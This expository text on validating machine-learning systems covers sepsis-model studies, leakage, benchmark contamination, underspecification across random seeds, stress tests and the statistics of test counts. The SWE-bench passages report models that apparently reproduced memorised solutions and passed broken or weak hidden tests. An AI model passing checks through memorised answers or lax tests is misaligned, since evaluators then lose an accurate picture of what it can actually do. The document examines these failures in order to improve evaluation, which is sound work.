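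Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospital on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations.

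Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered the billing codes Epic had used to identify sepsis too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. The low figure wasn't unique to Michigan. TechTarget described a meta-analysis in which researchers at Northwell Health searched for external tests of the model up to August 2025 and found an average AUROC of 0.65.

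The definition of sepsis alone can substantially change the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under one common in clinical research, and 0.85 under one used by public-health officials to count cases. The number of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. To interpret a reported AUROC, a hospital needs to know which definition was used.

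Dutta and colleagues' results also include a real example of the cataract problem. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and they are easy to score lower than someone who is seriously ill.

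Timing is another part of the reference standard, because an alert is of little use after the doctor has started treatment. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatments or tests, and found the model no better than a coin toss. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, the AUROC was 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for scores from before the first sign of treatment.

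### Patients whom nobody checked

Once the retinal clinic starts using its classifier, its records become misleading, because the clinic learns which of the patients it referred were ill, but not whether most of the others were.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have referable retinopathy, and the classifier refers 80 of them and misses 20. A specialist examines everyone it referred but only one in ten of the rest, and finds 2 of the 20 missed cases. The records therefore contain 82 confirmed cases, 80 of which the classifier referred, so its sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or about 98%, when it is actually 80%.

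If the clinic chose that one in ten at random, it can correct the figure. Each examined patient stands for ten, so the 2 missed cases become an estimated 20, which means that 80 of an estimated 100 cases were caught, or 80%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two missed cases, and the specialist might by chance have found none. The correction fails if the specialist examined people because they complained about their sight, since they are more likely to be ill than the others. The employer in the hiring example had a worse version of this problem, because it had no outcomes for the applicants it turned away.

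The same difficulty affects the largest test so far of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the study used only scores from before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new version's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90. This is a clear improvement, but the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. If the doctors and the model both missed a case, the study recorded the patient as not having sepsis and counted the model's prediction as correct.

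Alerts can also change the labels, because a doctor who sees one may order the culture and antibiotics that later make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived and found no significant difference, which is reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during their study, a practice known as silent testing.

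The patients a validation excludes also matter. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so an alert threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

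### Leakage

A test should show how a system does on new cases, using only the information it would have in use. Leakage happens when other information gets in during development or testing and makes the system look better than it is. The antibiotics in the first Epic model are one example. The retinal vendor could also cause leakage by dividing its collection into training and test sets by photograph instead of by patient. A photograph of one woman's left eye might then be in the training set and one of her right eye in the test set, and the classifier would get credit for recognising something about her unrelated to disease.

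In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 published papers in 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Some of the reviews in the survey's 2022 preprint found problems in most of the papers they examined, including 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology. These shares can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole, because people tend to check a field when they already suspect a problem.

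*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* re-examined four papers on predicting civil war that compared complex machine-learning models with logistic regression, a much older statistical method. It concluded that leakage invalidated the main findings of all four. In one of them, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Filling gaps this way uses patterns from the whole table, so the training data can pick up information from the test cases, and the test is no longer independent.

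Public collections make leakage easier because their users may not know where the cases came from. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). According to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*, they found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and 62 after checking quality, and judged that none of the 62 models had potential clinical use.

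Many developers had used what Roberts and colleagues called "Frankenstein" datasets, according to VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis*. Somebody had put these together from other datasets, with duplicate images. A team that trains on one collection and tests on another may then be testing on images its model has already seen, even though the collections have different names. Another fault was in the choice of healthy cases. Some came from children, who were much less likely to have COVID-19, so a model could do well by telling children from adults. (A later section deals with such shortcuts.)

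### Contamination and faulty coding tests

Developers train language models on a large part of the public web, which contains many benchmarks. Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in the training data. A high score may then reflect memorization instead of ability.

Developers can search the training data for the test questions, although exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders rarely have the data. Developers can also compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones of similar difficulty. Benchmark designers sometimes add a canary string to their files, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter those files out of their training data. If a model can complete the string, the filter probably failed. Anyone with access to a model can also give it part of a question and see whether it produces the rest. Failure doesn't prove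 that the training data were clean, because a model can benefit from text it can't recite.

OpenAI used this last method on a test of programming ability. In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, a model has to fix code in response to real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. Hidden tests check whether the fix works, so they serve as the reference standard. In 2024, OpenAI had experts screen the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

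OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tests whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had seen the benchmark's problems in training. GPT-5 was given each problem and its official solution, and had 15 turns to question each model in different ways. A second model judged how much detail the answers contained, and another check ruled out strong cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models could reproduce an official solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores.

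The hidden tests were faulty as well. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were missing from the problem description. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

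The reviewers picked problems that models found hard, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are unsound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination makes these faults worse. A programmer who has only the bug report has no reason to choose the name "get_annotation", but a model that has seen the official fix might choose it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't specify. So a strict test can reject good work and still pass a model because it has seen the answer.

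OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. It withdrew that advice in July. In eight months, the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to 80.3%. OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the full set), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, others were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass, and some task descriptions left out or misstated what the tests required.

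If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. The score can't show whether it did so through a weak test, a lucky guess or memory. The true number of broken tasks may also be higher because, like the unchecked patients at the retinal clinic, the tasks that the filter didn't flag were not reviewed closely.

### Asking for the right data in advance

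It is much cheaper to prevent these problems than to repair them, so the clinic should write down what it needs from the test data before anyone collects them. Its list might look like this:

| Requirement | What the clinic asks for |
|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 50 patients who have both cataracts and referable retinopathy, and photographs from the clinic's own camera |
| Proportions | Consecutive patients from yearly screening, including those with blurred photographs |
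| Reference standard | Three ophthalmologists grade each photograph separately, without seeing the classifier's output, and record where they disagree |
| Independence | No patient whose photographs the vendor used for training or tuning |
| Outcomes | Grades for every patient in the test. After launch, a specialist also examines a random one in ten of those marked "do not refer" |
| Reporting | Sensitivity and specificity for each important group, with the number of patients left out and the reasons |

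The first row affects how many patients the clinic must budget for. If a third of patients have cataracts and a tenth of those have referable retinopathy, the clinic needs about 1,500 patients to find 50 with both. It could reach 50 sooner by recruiting extra patients with cataracts, as long as it reports them separately or weights the results to match its usual mix of patients. Without this calculation, it might collect 300 photographs, find ten such patients, and learn very little about how the system performs on them.

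Results should be broken down by factors that might make the system fail, as well as by the usual age, sex and race. For the retinal classifier, those factors are cataracts, image quality and camera. Figures for small groups are uncertain, but an uncertain figure for cataract patients is more useful to the manager than a precise average that doesn't show how the system performs on them.

Some of the test data should come from places that had no part in developing the system. Even a good result from such an external test may not hold elsewhere. Researchers who compared nine hospitals found that the first Epic sepsis model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). In Wong and colleagues' test of the second version, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score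 of 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could have missed many patients or given its staff far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system test the model on its own patients.

Test data are also safer if the developer never sees them. The vendor could give the finished classifier to the clinic, or to an independent body, to run on photographs that the vendor doesn't have. Attempts need a limit, because a vendor that can keep submitting new versions will end up tuning the classifier to the hidden set. For language models, OpenAI now favours privately written tasks graded by trained people, and admits that this takes a lot of resources. Those who run coding tests also have to keep the answers out of the test environment. Epoch AI removes the later history of each project from the files it gives a model, because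 that history contains the human fix.

Finally, whoever collects the data should document its sources, who labelled it and how, which cases were left out, and which other datasets it includes. Such records would have let many COVID-19 researchers spot duplicate images before training their models. Checklists help people remember what to record. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* presents one for scientific papers, and mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that gathered more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires several of these practices for high-risk systems. The documentation also needs a date and a version number, because people add cases to datasets and correct their labels, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the data produced it.

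## Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Suppose the vendor has good data and trains its classifier twice, on the same photographs and with the same code. A number called the seed determines the classifier's random starting values and the random order in which training goes through the photographs, and the vendor uses a new seed the second time. Both classifiers have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on the test set, so the vendor ships the one that finished first. The clinic uses a different model of camera, and on its photographs one classifier would still find 90% of the sick patients and the other only 70%. The vendor can't tell from its test results whether it shipped the better one.

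*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2020) calls this problem underspecification. A pipeline, the full procedure developers follow to train and validate a model, is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The pipeline enforces a good score, but whether the model meets the other requirements can depend on accidents such as the seed, the order of the data or the hardware.

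Developers can forget requirements when they write prompts, but models that pass the same test can behave differently even if nobody forgot one. The clinic may have written down that the classifier must work with its camera, but the requirement has no effect on training if no photograph from that camera appears in the training or test data.

### A model with two inputs

A very small model shows how this works. It receives two numbers from each photograph. Let *a* be how dark the blood spots look in the green part of the image and *b* how dark they look in the red part, both measured from their averages, so that each has a mean of zero. The right answer is *a*. In all of the vendor's photographs, *b* happens to equal *a*. Now consider every model of the form:

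*w·a + (1 − w)·b*

Whatever *w* is, the output on the vendor's photographs is exactly *a*, so all these models get a perfect score on the test.

Suppose the clinic's camera has a bad red sensor, so that *b* is now independent of *a*, with the same variance *s²*. The model's error on a photograph is its output minus *a*, which simplifies to (1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*). The average of (*b* − *a*)² is 2*s²*, so the mean squared error is:

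*2s²(1 − w)²*

| *w* | Error on the vendor's test | Error at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.18*s²* |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5*s²* |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.98*s²* |
| 0 | 0 | 2*s²* |

A program that ignored the photograph and always answered zero would have an error of *s²*. The model in the last row has twice that error, despite its perfect test score.

The seed determines *w*. Suppose the model starts with random weights *u* on *a* and *v* on *b*, and gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts them in small steps until they add up to 1. Since *a* and *b* are equal in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays at *u* − *v*. Training therefore ends with *w* = (1 + *u* − *v*)/2. A seed that gives *u* = 0.3 and *v* = −0.1 produces the model with *w* = 0.7. A seed that gives *u* = −0.3 and *v* = 0.1 produces the one with *w* = 0.3,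 whose error at the clinic is more than five times as large.

Even a million more photographs from the vendor's camera would not reduce the uncertainty about *w*, but one photograph in which *a* and *b* differ would be enough to determine it.

Overfitting is a different fault. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new ones. An ordinary held-out test detects overfitting, and all the models in the table pass that test.

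Distribution shift also differs from underspecification, although it often exposes it. If the clinic's camera made every spot look half as dark in both colours, the data would shift but the models would still agree, because *a* and *b* would still be equal and every model would be wrong by the same amount, whatever its *w*. Developers can tell the two problems apart by training several models with different seeds and comparing them on the new photographs. If all the models fail in the same way, the developers need to look at the data or the target. If only some fail, the pipeline doesn't determine that behaviour.

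### Fifty image models and a new retinal camera

D'Amour and colleagues made this comparison for several kinds of model. They changed only the seed, checked that the resulting models did about equally well on the ordinary test, and then ran stress tests, which measure something that matters in use but the ordinary test leaves out.

D'Amour and Heller trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common design for recognising objects, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies had practically the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On some tests with pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded versions, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more. A copy that coped well with one kind of damage didn't necessarily cope well with another. The researchers report a similar pattern for BiT-L, a much larger model that its developers had first trained on 300 million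 images. For BiT-L, they changed the random seed only for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular task.

They also trained models to detect diabetic retinopathy and a related swelling of the retina, and tried them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The seed made more difference there than the ordinary test would have led anyone to expect. This is close to the situation of the clinic's manager. In a similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy within groups of patients with different skin types varied. (Laypeople trained by dermatologists had estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of those labels may be wrong.)

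The team deliberately checked these research models only on randomly held-out data. Regulators require more of a medical product, so approved retinal systems may not have the same fault, but the experiments show that a good held-out score wouldn't rule it out.

The other cases involved models that used text, hospital records and genomes. Language models trained with different seeds differed in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation. Models that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, differed in how much they relied on the patient's physiology and how much on patterns in hospital routine. Those that relied more on routine could go wrong if the hospital changed when it ordered blood tests. Models that predicted disease from patients' genes differed in how well they carried over from one population to another.

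### One hundred language models

The effect was large in an earlier experiment on language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions started from the same BERT weights and used the same training examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On an ordinary test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

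McCoy and colleagues then used a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on crude rules. One such rule is to say that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This rule often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On five kinds of pair that break the rule, the accuracy of the 100 versions was:

| What makes the rule fail | Lowest | Average | Highest |
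|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| An extra phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A relative clause, such as "who the judge advised" | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best versions were only moderately good. A developer who had trained only one version and tested it on swapped subjects and objects might have concluded that BERT understands simple grammar fairly well or not at all, depending on the version.

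Comparing seeds finds behaviour that the pipeline does not determine, but it misses faults that the pipeline produces every time. In the last row, almost every version wrongly concluded from "the senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. The versions agreed because the pipeline reliably produces models with this fault.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts later work that found the same 100 versions fell into two distinct groups. One group used grammar and did relatively well on the difficult pairs, while the other treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words. The two groups sat in separate "basins", meaning that gradually changing a model from one group into a model from the other would make it worse along the way.

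### Whether larger models vary less

BERT is tiny by current standards. Researchers have found some evidence that larger models trained on more data all end up behaving alike, but the results depend on what they measure.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied language models trained from scratch with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model in which training had been unstable. The models' individual answers were much less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. If the four answers to a question are equally common, that means two models choose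 the same answer about 62% of the time. Small models guess a lot, so some of this disagreement is about questions that neither model could answer.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models from the same collection. Late in training, larger models became more alike faster than smaller ones, and the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed well on common words, but on rare words they were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. A typical validation test contains few rare cases, so it may miss these differences.

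Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a case where a larger model needed fewer training examples to reach a reliable result. They took two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, replaced part of each with random numbers 80 times, and retrained the resulting copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two clusters. One cluster failed to answer in the required format and scored close to zero, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. Copies of the model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached the better level, but they split in the same way when the mixture contained fewer questions, so the larger model's outcome still depended on chance when it had too few examples.

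In one older comparison, the larger model was less stable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large on a paraphrase-recognition task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. Some of that variation comes from the test set, since models that are equally good overall can score differently on a particular few hundred questions. Without this effect, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points. A small test can therefore account for much of the apparent spread between seeds, as it did for BERT-Base, or very little of it, as it did for BERT-Large.

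Recent experiments also find large differences in behaviour that developers add or change by fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with about a billion parameters ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish model that its developers trained with three seeds on identical data. They counted 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials of how the model describes its own identity, and they stopped paying attention to one-point differences between training recipes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that people usually report. A developer who ignores this variation may announce an improvement that a second run would not reproduce.

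None of these experiments repeats the training of a model as large as those companies now sell. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning large models, because of the cost. On present evidence, larger models probably vary less on skills they learn easily from plentiful examples. There is much less reason to expect this for rare cases or for safety behaviour that depends on a short round of fine-tuning.

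### Equal accuracy and different patients

Two models with the same accuracy can also disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two retinal classifiers are each wrong about 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients. They could disagree about anywhere from 0 patients, if they are wrong about the same 100, to 200, if their errors don't overlap.

In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, pairs of BERT versions agreed on an average of 93.1% of the ordinary test examples. All 100 versions were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526. On the other 2,763, or 28%, some versions were right and others were wrong.

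This matters most when the output decides what happens to someone. If a hiring model rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, the employer can't justify the rejection by pointing to the model's accuracy. People can be arbitrary too, and two ophthalmologists sometimes disagree about a photograph, but a patient can ask for a second ophthalmologist. Rerunning the same classifier on the same photograph will normally give the same answer, so the clinic would have to keep several equally good classifiers, or a human grader, to offer her a real second opinion.

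### When no test could settle the question

In the model with two inputs, the vendor can find *w* by collecting photographs in which the inputs differ, or by looking inside the model. The employer who wanted to know whether applicants were diligent had a harder problem, because its records were consistent both with early leavers being lazy and with their having bad managers.

Mukundan and colleagues call such a hidden trait non-identifiable. More records wouldn't show why people leave, and neither would inspecting every calculation in the employer's model, because the calculations show only how the model reached its forecast.

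They give the example of an epidemic. Suppose a health authority records 1,000 cases. Perhaps 2,000 people are infected and the authority has found half of them, or perhaps 10,000 are infected and it has found a tenth. Both accounts fit the records and might forecast next week's count equally well, but they call for different responses. Testing a random sample of the population could show which is right.

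Developers can accidentally hide this kind of ambiguity. Many training methods include a regulariser, a rule that favours simpler models, such as those with small weights. In the two-input example, this would favour equal weights on *a* and *b*, so *w* would be about 0.5 for every seed. The models would all behave alike, but the vendor would have no evidence that 0.5 was right, and it is wrong at the clinic. More generally, Mukundan and colleagues point out that a regulariser can select a model that the data don't identify.

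Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the answer. If 2,000 infections would already justify opening another ward, the authority can open it without knowing whether there are 10,000. Mukundan and colleagues suggest checking whether an action is justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open, and restricting the action if it isn't.

### Testing the model that people will use

The vendor must test the exact model it delivers to the clinic. A published study of the same design, trained on the same data by the same team, is evidence about the training pipeline, but the clinic's copy may come from a different run and behave differently. The vendor must also repeat the stress tests each time it retrains the model, even if it changes only the random seed.

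A vendor that wants to make a claim about its pipeline needs to run it several times, and three may not be enough. If one run in five produces a bad model, there is about a 51% chance (0.8³) that three runs will all produce good ones. It takes 14 runs to reduce the chance of missing the problem to below 5%. A developer can afford 14 runs for a retinal classifier but not for a large language model, for which it may be able to repeat only the fine-tuning.

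The vendor might try to avoid the problem by training many models and keeping the one with the best ordinary score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* reports BERT-Base runs in which the top 15% of seeds on one set of examples were only 0.09% better than average on another, so selecting by score would have gained almost nothing. The score is also a poor guide to how the chosen model handles a new camera.

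Stress tests should be based on the statement of intended use. The clinic should test the model on photographs from its present camera, photographs taken through cloudy lenses, and the off-centre photographs that inexperienced staff take. It should set a pass mark for each test before seeing any results, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves. D'Amour and Heller expect developers to have to revise such tests repeatedly as requirements change and people use the system in new places.

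Disagreement among equally good models is also worth reporting because it shows where the data do not determine the answer. The clinic could have a human grader review the photographs on which five classifiers disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to the written principles that companies give their language models. It compares twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the written principles 5 to 13 times as often, so disagreement helped locate gaps and contradictions in them.

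Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), language models received programming tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. On many of those tasks, a model interpreted the description the same way every time it was asked, so the user had no sign that anything was missing. The clinic should therefore still have someone check a random sample of the patients on whom all five classifiers agree.

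### The case against stress tests

A sceptic could object that stress tests only shift the problem to choosing the right tests, and that a vendor that knows which tests were chosen can train its model to pass them. D'Amour and Heller recommend adding altered images to the training data as one way to improve results. If the vendor adds artificially blurred photographs and then tests on the same kind of blur, a pass is weak evidence that the model can handle the blur that a cataract causes.

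*ufakzeka-1* reports that the developers had added training examples containing the exact questions from one of their behavioural tests. Another test, which checked whether the model refused certain requests, reused a template from its safety training.

A harder problem is the number of stress tests needed. Suppose the small model had *k* inputs instead of two, all equal in the vendor's photographs. The ordinary test would establish only that the weights add up to 1, so *k* − 1 of them could still take any value. A stress test that varies only one input reveals one weight, so the vendor would need *k* − 1 such tests. A real classifier works with thousands of pixels and can combine them in countless ways, and the results from the fifty ResNet models showed that doing well on one stress test may be a poor predictor of doing well on another.

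The objection means that passing a set of stress tests doesn't show that a model is safe in general. It is weaker against a claim about one clinic, which has one camera, a known group of patients and a short list of common problems. The clinic can also make the tests hard to game by using real photographs and hiding them from the vendor, as it would for the ordinary test. Without stress tests, the manager would have only the ordinary test score. Somebody chose that test too, and the classifier that works with her camera got the same score as the one that doesn't.

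## What testing can establish in familiar situations

Testing works best when the test cases closely resemble those the system will handle in use. Suppose the clinic's test photographs come from its own patients and camera, ophthalmologists have graded all of them, and the manager is testing the exact classifier she plans to use. She can then draw conclusions about future patients, but the strength of those conclusions depends on the number of patients in the test and on two assumptions.

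The calculations below assume that the test patients and future patients come from the same population, with the same mix of ages, cataracts and disease. They also assume that cases are independent, so an error on one patient doesn't make an error on the next more likely. If future patients differ from the test patients, the calculations don't apply to them.

### What 300 clean trials show

Consider a system that fails on an unknown fraction *p* of cases. It gets any one case right with probability 1 − *p*, and it gets *n* independent cases in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* successes and no failures, a tester can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean run would be surprising. By convention, a run is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is therefore the *p* for which:

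*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had at most about a 5% chance of passing them all. The probability that the failure rate is below 1% can differ from 95%, since it also depends on what the tester knew about the system beforehand.

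A single failure makes the test considerably more expensive:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

A tester has to count every attempt. Suppose a vendor's system fails 1% of the time, and the vendor runs 20 separate tests of 300 cases each. The vendor has about a 63% chance of getting at least one test with no failures, and could report only that test. If the vendor changes the system after each failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier successes belong to a different version.

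The retinal classifier misses about one sick patient in ten, so the manager needs to estimate a common error rather than put a bound on a rare one. If the classifier finds 45 of 50 sick patients, its sensitivity on the test is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. To narrow the interval to three percentage points either side, she would need about 385 sick patients. If one in ten people screened is sick, she would have to screen nearly 4,000 people to find them.

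### Why related cases count for less

Suppose the clinic tests the classifier on 300 photographs, ten of each of 30 patients, and finds no errors. If the classifier is always right or always wrong about a given patient, the clinic has 30 trials, not 300, and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Usually the cases are related less closely than that. Statisticians use ρ for the correlation between results in the same group, and *m* for the size of each group. As a rough guide, *n* cases then carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

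*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

With two photographs per patient and a correlation of 0.6 between them, 300 photographs provide about as much information as 188 independent ones. Language-model benchmarks have the same problem when a thousand questions are made by changing the names and numbers in twenty templates.

Asking a model the same question many times also produces related cases. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

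If a model answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly every time and the other 40 incorrectly every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, because a different 200 questions might have been easier or harder for it. Running each question a hundred times wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, but adding more questions would.

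NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A buyer will ask her own questions, so a difference that holds only for the benchmark's questions gives her little reason to prefer one model over the other.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. When its assumptions hold, this method gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. It also shows where the variation comes from. For example, the tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on problems about whether an argument is logically valid. Their results varied more from question to question on the word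 problems, while their answers to the same question were less consistent on the logic problems.

Generalized accuracy is still accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. If the benchmark's designers never sampled from a defined population, it is hard to say which questions count as similar, and the buyer has no particular reason to think hers do.

### Failures too rare to test for

Under the 3/*n* rule, testing can feasibly establish a failure rate of one in a thousand, but not the far lower rates that aircraft makers need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistical methods couldn't establish the reliability of life-critical software because they would require an impractical amount of testing. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become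 rarer as programmers fix bugs, didn't remove the problem.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. A useful way to see it is to ask what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and a tester knows nothing else about it, so that every failure rate seemed equally plausible to her beforehand. The chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is then:

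*t / (t + s)*

For another *t* hours, that is one half. For ten times as long as the test, it is only 1 in 11.

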